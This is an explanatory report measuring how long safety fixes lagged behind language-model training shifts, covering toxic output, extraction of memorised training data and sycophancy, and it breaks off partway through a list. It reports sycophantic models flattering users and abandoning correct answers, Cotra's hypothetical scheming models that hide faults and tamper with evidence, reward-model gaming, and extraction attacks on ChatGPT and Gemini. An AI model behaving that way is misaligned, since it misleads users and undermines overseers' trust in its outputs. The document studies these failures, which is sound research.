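# How long safety practice lagged behind earlier shifts in language-model training

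## What changed in each training shift, and how is a safety lag counted?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models in several stages, then sell access to them as chatbots or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Training methods have changed more than once since 2020. A *training shift* is a change, adopted by most leading developers, in how they train the language models they deploy.

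New training methods tend to bring new failures. For instance, a model trained to please human judges may flatter its users. Someone then has to notice the failure, find out how often it occurs and work out how to remove it. The *safety lag* is the time from a training shift's first deployment to one of these steps. The two dates are hard to choose, and for some shifts the date of first deployment is disputed.

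### From next-word prediction to human feedback

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. A model with no further training is a *base model*.

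When OpenAI (2020) first offered its base model GPT-3 to outside customers, it described the service as "text in, text out". The customer supplied some text, and the model returned a continuation that fitted the pattern. Customers typically included a few examples of the task to get useful results, and a plain request without them could go wrong. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example reported in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the output may turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model is predicting how a random web page would continue.

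*Instruction tuning* is further training of a base model on examples of instructions and good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good responses by hand, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors themselves. At this stage the model still learns to predict the next token, but in text that shows the desired behaviour. Other research groups had tuned models on instructions built from academic test sets. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to two of these models, in 78% of comparisons with FLAN and 79% with T0. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that academic sets lean towards classification and question answering, which made up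 about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

Written examples can only go so far, and the next stage uses judgments instead. The contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r, as an estimate of how much people would like the response. The formula that ties the scores to the human choices is

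P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater would choose A. The training penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the rater chooses A, and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the rater chooses B. In the second case, the algorithm moves the scores closer together. Because only the difference matters, scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the average score of the contractors' own written responses to zero.

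Two features of this step matter for later failures. First, the judgments are noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. Second, the formula has no term for truth. If raters prefer A because it is longer or agrees with them, r(A) rises just as it would for a better answer.

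The last stage is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The instruction-tuned model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. It also needs a brake, since a model under this pressure can find responses that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximize was

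r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now in training gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave it, and β sets how hard the brake presses. A response that the older model would almost never have produced has to earn a much higher score to be worth producing.

The whole procedure, from human comparisons through reward model to reinforcement learning, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to the GPT-3 of equal size in 85% of comparisons. They preferred even an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that RLHF took less than 2% of the computing power and data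 of pretraining. A developer that already had a base model could make this shift without starting again.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes reasoning training as adding large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Agents also run commands, open files or search the web over many steps, with each result shaping the next step, whereas an InstructGPT training episode ended after one response.

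### Four releases and their start dates

The *start date* of a shift is the day a developer first offered users a model trained in the new way. Four OpenAI releases mark the shifts.

- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opens its API to the GPT-3 family. Base models become a product.
- 27 January 2022: OpenAI makes the InstructGPT models the default on the API.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI (2022) launches ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
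- 12 September 2024: OpenAI (2024) releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in ChatGPT and the API.

The GPT-3 date is when the API opened as a private beta, with an application process and a review of each customer's product before it could go live. Customers were building on it from the first day, and three months later, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product. The exact day of the ChatGPT launch comes from an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI trained ChatGPT using the existing InstructGPT procedure with slight differences in data collection, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. ChatGPT is important because it gave the public free access to a model of this type.

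The two middle shifts have disputed start dates. OpenAI announced InstructGPT as the default for API customers in January 2022, but noted in a footnote that it had deployed an earlier version in January 2021. Ouyang and colleagues add that the earlier version was trained only on written demonstrations. The start of instruction tuning could therefore be January 2021, when the first models were offered, or 27 January 2022, when InstructGPT became the default.

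RLHF is harder to date. The January 2022 announcement presents it as the technique behind InstructGPT, but a footnote says that the models actually on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the difference. Scale, a data-labelling company, supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it was well placed to know. By its account, davinci-002 was trained with supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored highly, while davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, was trained with PPO against a reward model. On a strict reading, then, RLHF as the research paper describes it reached API customers ten months after the announcement and two days before ChatGPT.

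Both dates are defensible. The November date fits the definition of RLHF, but the January models had already learned from the same pool of human ratings. Training on the outputs that raters liked best also passes on the raters' tastes, including the bad ones, so a failure that comes from those tastes could have entered products in January. The choice of date can matter more than anything else in the calculation. For a failure first measured on 31 December 2022, the lag is 338 days from the January date and 33 days from the November one. Where a lag depends on this choice, it is best to give both numbers.

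### The dates in a failure's history

After the start date come five further dates.

- *First report*: the earliest dated public record of the failure in a deployed or tested system. A user's screenshot on a forum is enough, and so is a line in the developer's own launch notes.
- *First measurement*: the publication of the first study that gives the failure a rate or a score.
- *Stopgap*: a product change that limits the failure without removing its cause in training. Examples are a cap on the length of conversations, a filter on outputs, a return to the previous model, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message).
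- *Routine testing*: the point at which developers test for the failure before each main release and publish the result.
- *Lasting repair*: the failure rate falls on a test that played no part in training, and stays low through two further main releases at more than one developer.

These steps don't have to happen in the order listed. A stopgap can arrive within days, long before anyone has measured the failure, and some failures are measured before they become public scandals.

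The standard for a lasting repair is deliberately high. Developers can lower the score on a known test by training on similar material, with little change elsewhere. They also train each new model again, with new data and a new reward model, so a fault missing from one release may return in the next. A repair is dated to the release with which the lower rate first held at a second developer, but nobody can record that date until the two further releases needed to confirm the repair are out.

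A failure may also have been predicted before the start date. A prediction is either an argument that the failure will occur or evidence of it from a related system, recorded before the new product exists. The ChatGPT launch post contains a first report and refers to earlier predictions. OpenAI wrote that the model was often too wordy, which is a first report on launch day and so a lag of zero. It attributed the fault to trainers' preference for longer answers and to what it called well-known problems of over-optimization, citing research from 2020 and from earlier in 2022. Predictions belong in the record because they change what a long lag means. The delay may be the time needed to discover a failure nobody foresaw, but ignorance is a weaker excuse if researchers had described the failure two years earlier.

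A warning may count as a prediction under one start date but not another. The January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT cautioned that models trained to follow instructions might become easier to misuse, since they would follow harmful instructions too. This came ten months before ChatGPT but a year after the first instruction-tuned models on the API, so it counts as a prediction if the shift began with ChatGPT, but not if it began with those earlier models.

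### One invented failure, several lags

The following failure and its dates are invented. A developer releases a chatbot trained in a new way. When users ask it to tidy a document, it sometimes converts the prices into dollars without telling them.

| Day | Event | Type of date |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | A researcher warns in a paper that the new training could cause unrequested edits | Prediction |
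| 0 | The developer offers the chatbot to users | Start date |
| 170 | A user posts an invoice with altered prices | First report |
| 180 | The developer adds a line to the system prompt that forbids currency conversion | Stopgap |
| 300 | A university group publishes a test and finds altered prices in 14% of documents | First measurement |
| 540 | Leading developers begin to publish results on such a test before each main release | Routine testing |
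| 730 | New models at two developers bring the rate below 1% on a fresh test, and their next two releases keep it there | Lasting repair |

In this invented history, the developer can truthfully say it dealt with the problem in ten days (day 170 to day 180), and a critic can just as truthfully say it took two years (day 0 to day 730), because they chose different start and end points. The ten-day figure leaves out the first 170 days, when the chatbot was altering prices and no public record of it existed. It also counts a line in the system prompt as a fix. The university group ran its test through the API, where business customers write their own system prompts, so the fault was still there four months after the stopgap.

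A safety lag, as defined above, always runs from the start date. The invented failure therefore has five safety lags: 170 days to the first report, 180 to the stopgap, 300 to the first measurement, 540 to routine testing and 730 to the lasting repair. The ten days between the first report and the stopgap are also useful to know, but they are a response time. A table that mixed response times with safety lags would make the developers with the most visible failures look the quickest.

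Many real failures have no date of lasting repair to enter in the last line of their table. If the invented failure were still unrepaired when counted on day 600, we would know only that its lag to lasting repair exceeds 600 days. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, a term from the study of survival times, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. A failure that arrived with ChatGPT and still lacked a lasting repair on 1 October 2026 would have a lag of at least 1,401 days.

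A case that was still unrepaired on the day of the count should stay in the record, with its lag marked as a minimum. Leaving such cases out would keep the quick repairs and drop the slow ones, and entering the 1,401 days as a final figure would treat the repair as if it had come on the day of the count. Either mistake makes the lag look shorter than it is. Including minimums rules out an ordinary average but often still allows a median across cases.

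### The comparison with software security

Software security researchers have counted such delays for much longer. Someone introduces a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) into the code, someone finds it and reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers release a corrected version (a patch), and the public learns of the flaw (disclosure). The patch often comes before disclosure, which is the first big difference from language models. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) reports that the team at npm, a large public store of JavaScript code, notifies a package's maintainers before publishing a flaw. If a fix arrives within 45 days, the team publishes the flaw and fix together. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before disclosure in about 86% of cases and after it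 in about 6%. A user who posts a chatbot's strange reply gives the developer no such notice, so a delay counted from disclosure starts before a fix is ready.

Even with good records, the choice of dates can determine whether a lag is positive or negative. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a store of Java packages, and found 40 vulnerabilities for which the maintainers had written the fix before official disclosure but released it only afterwards. The lag after disclosure is negative if it is counted to when the fix was written, but positive if it is counted to the release. Between disclosure and release, people who depended on the package had no fix to install. Language models have the same gap between a training method that works in a research paper and a product that uses it.

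In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. They gave each metric exactly one start and one end, because its values can't be compared if the start changes unannounced. They left the interval open where they found no patch, and they did not count a third party's workaround as a patch.

Their data also show that a recorded date can fall long after the event. Of their dates for the first attack, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a whole backlog at once, and the attacks had begun earlier, often by years. Similarly, a first report shows only that a failure had become visible by that date, and users may have met it long before anyone wrote it down.

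A software patch is easier to verify than a fix to a language model. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) could check whether an attack used a particular flaw by running it against the program before and after the patch. The attack had to crash the old version but not the new one. A language model's failure is usually measured as a rate, and a lower rate on one set of prompts doesn't establish that the rate is lower on others. The history of a model failure therefore needs separate dates for measurement and routine testing, which the software timeline doesn't need.

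However, software has a delay that hosted models mostly avoid, because a patch does nothing until people install it. For the Firefox browser fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined, the median time between a fix appearing publicly in the source code and the release that included it was 19 days. An update sent through Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes about a week to reach 90% of the Windows machines enrolled. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI cited this kind of control as one reason for selling GPT-3 through an API in 2020 instead of releasing the model for download.

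Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 13.3 days between the public disclosure of a security flaw and evidence of a patch, in cases where the patch evidence came later. The middle half of those cases fell between about 5 and 42 days. They could not count from the flaw's introduction because their records do not date it. Training shifts can be counted from launch because their launch dates are public, even if there are sometimes two competing dates. The 13.3 days should therefore be compared with the time from first report to repair, which is 560 days in the invented example, and not with the full safety lag of 730 days.

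## How long did it take to make base models fit for products?

The first shift was the sale of base models, which began with OpenAI's API on 11 June 2020. These models had learned from some abusive and private text, so GPT-3 could continue an innocent prompt with hateful text, and similar models could repeat personal details from web pages word for word. Instruction tuning and RLHF were partly attempts to fix base models. Researchers had measured both failures within about six months of the API's opening. Toxic output took almost three years to fall to a low published rate, and memorised text still had no lasting fix in January 2026.

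### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI had worried about selling or releasing such models well before GPT-3. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version and released one about 8% of its size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it might turn out to be wrong.

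In May 2019 OpenAI turned the experiment into a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out. It released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), just under nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI drew five conclusions at the end of GPT-2's staged release. People found the model's text convincing, with a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the next size down. Extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda, as a partner institute showed for four ideologies. The model's text was hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Finally, the field needed standards for studying bias. OpenAI also thought staged release was worth repeating,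 according to MIT Technology Review.

These conclusions are mostly about people using the model to deceive others. None concerns memorised private text, although the full GPT-2 turned out to contain plenty of it.

The focus on disinformation carried over to GPT-3. OpenAI capped the length of the API's outputs because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the cap had little effect on policy violations in a later pilot study. By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

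### Measuring toxic text

In 2019, researchers found that certain nonsensical prompts made GPT-2 produce toxic text, so this failure was predictable before GPT-3 went on sale. The first large measurement of toxic output to include GPT-3 came in September 2020, three months after OpenAI opened the API.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It drew 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, so that the set would not be almost entirely harmless text, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a widely used automated scorer, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

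GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of toxic prompts and 50% of harmless ones. The much smaller GPT-2 had nearly the same rates (88% and 48%).

The 50% figure is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.027.

This would be about one toxic continuation in 37. Some prompts were much riskier than others, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale, but a rate like that is a serious problem for a product that writes thousands of replies a day.

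Tools like Perspective also tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. In a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs, Perspective's labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues then tried several repairs on GPT-2. Forbidding a list of bad words only reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 43%. Training the model further on non-toxic web text reduced it to 23%. A method that steers the model while it writes reduced it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The researchers also sampled this method only ten times per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

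The training data explains some of this. The same scorer rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set as toxic, and at least 40,000 documents in the full set had been shared on a Reddit forum that Reddit had quarantined. OpenAI later admitted that it had first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material from the model's training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

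### AI Dungeon and the first filters

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the startup Latitude, ran into the problem with paying customers. The player types an action, and the model writes what happens next. Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, dates the launch to December 2019 and Latitude's early access to the GPT-3 API to the following summer. The first version ran on GPT-2, so one could measure the lags in this section from its launch, six months before the API opened, which would make each lag six months longer.

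In early 2021, some AI Dungeon players were creating stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. Accounts differ on who acted first. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude became aware of the stories and approached OpenAI. According to Simonite's report, copied in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system revealed the stories, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

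Latitude had to choose between using OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games, and quickly building its own. It chose to build, and switched its filter on in late April 2021. OpenAI's filters must have existed by then, so a stopgap was available within about ten months of the API's opening.

The new filter worked badly. TechSpot reported that it blocked a player who mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". It also automatically banned some players by mistake. Human moderators read private stories to check what the filter had flagged, which angered players whose stories involved only adults. On 27 May, Latitude learned that about 100 extracts from players' stories had appeared on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the extracts to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect the same kind of content.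 Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021. In an announcement that month, quoted by Techdirt, it said a new arrangement with OpenAI would produce fewer false alarms.

Players were not always to blame for the offending text. Latitude had fine-tuned its model on adventure stories, and community members found unsafe material in them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then discovered that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data. The game kept generating such content, and some players were banned for passages they had not written. Punishing users for text that a filter catches presumes that they caused it, which is a poor assumption with a base model.

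OpenAI was also trying to change the model itself. In June 2021, a year after the API opened, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison published *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They trained GPT-3 further on 80 written answers to sensitive questions, and human raters judged the new model's answers closer to the intended values. The method needed little data, but someone had to decide in advance which topics and values to cover.

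The filters improved more slowly. By March 2022 OpenAI had built its own classifiers for hate, violence, harassment, self-harm and erotic content, and was also using them to remove it from training data. In August 2022, 26 months after the API opened, OpenAI released the Moderation endpoint, which let API customers check text for similar categories of content for free. The endpoint was still a stopgap because it left the model unchanged.

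### What InstructGPT repaired

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API 19 months after the API opened, and had offered an early version at seven months. The published results are for slightly different research models, so they closely approximate what customers received.

Raters still preferred InstructGPT in a fairer comparison, in which Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a well-written prompt with examples, as experienced customers did. They chose the full-size InstructGPT 71% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as strongly as those who had. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the model trained on written demonstrations, and ranked the models trained with RLHF highest.

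InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, human evaluators rated its answers both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. An automated version of the test showed a larger gain, but TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that this version overstated the improvement. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

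The toxicity results are less impressive. OpenAI ran the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The average toxicity scores for the largest models were as follows.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.400 |

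Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, but it responded more strongly to instructions. Asking it to be respectful lowered its toxicity score, while the same request made no difference to GPT-3's. Asking for bias raised InstructGPT's score much further than GPT-3's. Both models' scores are high because OpenAI deliberately included many toxic prompts. Human raters confirmed the pattern when the models were given no instruction or asked to be respectful. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

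After 19 months, InstructGPT had therefore partly fixed the problem of toxic text. A developer could now reduce toxicity by adding a sentence to the prompt, but a malicious user could increase it the same way. OpenAI wrote that solving this would require models to refuse some instructions.

RLHF also made the model worse at some other tasks, which OpenAI called an *alignment tax*. Its main remedy was adding some of GPT-3's original training text to the reinforcement learning. This had mixed results for the largest model when it was tested without examples in the prompt.

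| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next event) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Each test has its own scale, and higher is better on all of them. The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little of it on DROP. With examples in the prompt, the final model came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP and matched it on SQuADv2. In a test on the smallest model, OpenAI raised β, the penalty for departing from the older model, to 100 times its usual value and still could not recover the losses.

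The low cost of fine-tuning with human feedback probably helped it spread. OpenAI reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the base models, even though the research began as long-term safety work rather than a commercial project. However, the method also gave models a tendency to flatter users, known as sycophancy.

### Toxic text after InstructGPT

Testing for toxic text became common before developers had a good way to fix the problem. *GLaM*, a paper on a large Google model, came out in December 2021, 18 months after the API opened. It used the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark and cited two earlier studies that had done so. OpenAI used the same benchmark for InstructGPT a month later. It is reasonable to date the start of routine testing to around then, though Google was not selling GLaM and many developers published no comparable tests.

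GPT-4 brought a clear fall in the rate in March 2023, 33 months after the start date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 produced toxic outputs on *RealToxicityPrompts* 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In July 2023, at 37 months, Meta reported almost no toxic outputs from the chat versions of Llama 2 on a different test.

It is hard to tell whether this fix lasted, because developers changed what they measured. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the safety report published with the model, reports how well the model avoids producing hateful and other forbidden content when users ask for it. This test is more useful for a chatbot, but it doesn't continue the earlier series of measurements. Still, toxic replies to ordinary prompts seem to have become rare in the leading chat models.

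InstructGPT's weakness when told to be biased has lasted longer. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions, including an instruction not to worry about offending people. The toxic posts stopped after xAI removed those instructions, but the underlying model could still produce such posts.

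### Memorised private text

Before GPT-3 went on sale, research had shown that smaller networks could memorise rare strings from their training data. In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2, a large language model, could too. They generated a great deal of text with it, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. They confirmed that 604 were, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

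This was six months after the API opened and 13 months after anyone could download the full GPT-2. The 604 passages show that the text was in the model and that an outsider could extract it. They are a third of a carefully chosen sample, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter private text. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones, which suggested that GPT-3, a much larger model, would memorise even more.

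An obvious fix was to remove duplicates from the training data, since a model learns a passage better when it is repeated. Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (July 2021), 13 months after the start date. Removing duplicates made their models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage occurring ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. Removing duplicates is therefore very effective against repeated text, but some of the passages that Carlini and colleagues recovered had come from a single document.

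Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the customer prompts they used to train InstructGPT, and they listed leaks of private data among the known harms of language models. But their evaluations covered truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and did not test for memorised text.

Chat training did make the failure harder to see, because a chatbot normally answers the user's question and seldom drifts into reciting a web page. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which showed that ChatGPT still held training text and could be made to release it. For about $200 in API fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal details. They had told OpenAI about the weakness 90 days before publishing. Ordinary tests had made ChatGPT look much safer than it was, and the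 finding counts against any claim that RLHF had repaired the problem. The paper appeared 41 months after GPT-3 went on sale and a year after ChatGPT launched.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models released in 2025. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 they recovered only about 4% before it refused to continue, even after repeated attempts to bypass its safeguards. A famous novel is easier to extract because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, so these figures don't measure how much private information could be recovered. But they show that commercial models still stored long passages and that developers differed greatly in how well they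 prevented extraction. Memorised text had not yet been lastingly repaired, so it is a censored case with a lag of at least 66 months.

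## How long did it take for sycophancy to be measured, tested for and reduced?

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or against their interests. It might praise a weak essay because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer because the user seems doubtful. Base models learned toxic text from the web, but RLHF is a plausible source of sycophancy, because raters can prefer responses that agree with them. Researchers still dispute how much sycophancy comes from RLHF and how much from earlier training.

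Researchers predicted sycophancy before RLHF-trained models reached customers, and Anthropic had measured it by the end of 2022. Testing for it before release and reducing it took longer. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test until after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and there is still no lasting fix.

### Cotra's warning

On 21 September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge the candidates only by how they behave in interviews and trials. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help. Others are "schemers" with their own plans, or "sycophants" who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term.

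The child stands for the people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training. Trainers reward what looks good to them, so they may end up with a model that pursues only their approval. Cotra's example is a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money. It might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the scheme collapses.

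Cotra's post appeared 128 days before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, so it counts as a prediction under either start date for RLHF. She was writing about systems much more powerful than today's chatbots, and her sycophants would fake evidence and tamper with cameras. But the mechanism she described also applies to a chatbot that flatters its users.

Cotra also saw a problem with the obvious fix, which is to mark down bad responses when people notice them. The model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to hide its faults. She thought it would be hard to tell which had happened if the model were good enough at hiding them.

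### The first measurement

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first measurement of sycophancy in December 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used a language model to generate the test questions, which is much faster than writing them by hand. In the sycophancy tests, invented users briefly describe themselves and then ask a multiple-choice question. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such user, a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT.

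The questions covered politics, philosophy and research on language processing. They had no agreed answers, so the model had no factual reason to choose the one the user would like. The score was the share of answers that matched the user's view. On a question with two options, a model that ignored that view would match it about half the time.

Perez and colleagues found that larger models matched the user's view more often, up to the largest they tested, which had 52 billion parameters. RLHF, which developers had adopted partly to make models safer, did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it.

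The first measurement of sycophancy came about 11 months after the January 2022 start date and at most 33 days after the November one. The same paper can serve as the first report, but Perez and colleagues had tested Anthropic's internal models. Nobody had yet shown that the chatbots people were using were also sycophantic.

### A cheap remedy

In August 2023, Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They first repeated the opinion tests on PaLM, a family of Google base models, and on Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Scaling from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and scaling to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning increased it by 26.0% for the smallest model.

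Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 plainly wrong addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, to test whether a model would agree with something false, which the opinion tests can't show. When the user gave no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected the statements close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the statement, the models tended to agree with statements they had otherwise rejected, so the failure was not due to a lack of knowledge.

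To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues trained language models further on true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They made the claims from labelled examples in 17 public datasets. In each training example, an invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim, but the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

The researchers first removed any claim that the model got wrong when no user opinion was attached. If a model can't reliably tell true claims from false ones, the correct responses are effectively random to it, and it may learn to guess whenever a user expresses a view. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums without this filtering and was almost perfect with it.

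The extra training took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Agreement with users' opinions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The larger models also stopped accepting the false sums, although the new training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

The remedy therefore worked much better on facts than on opinions. Instruction tuning had raised the smallest model's agreement with opinions by 26.0%, and the remedy lowered it by 8.8%, about a third of the increase.

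Wei and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. They thought extra training data or hidden instructions might explain this. But Wang and colleagues had already got a different result for ChatGPT with a different test in 2023. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that invalid and often absurd criticism misled ChatGPT on between 22% and more than 70% of problems it had first solved correctly, depending on the set of problems.

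### Sycophancy in commercial chatbots

A broader study of released models followed in October 2023, 21 months after the January start date and 11 months after the November one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 on four tasks that resemble ordinary use more closely than a multiple-choice quiz does.

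- *Feedback*: The user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
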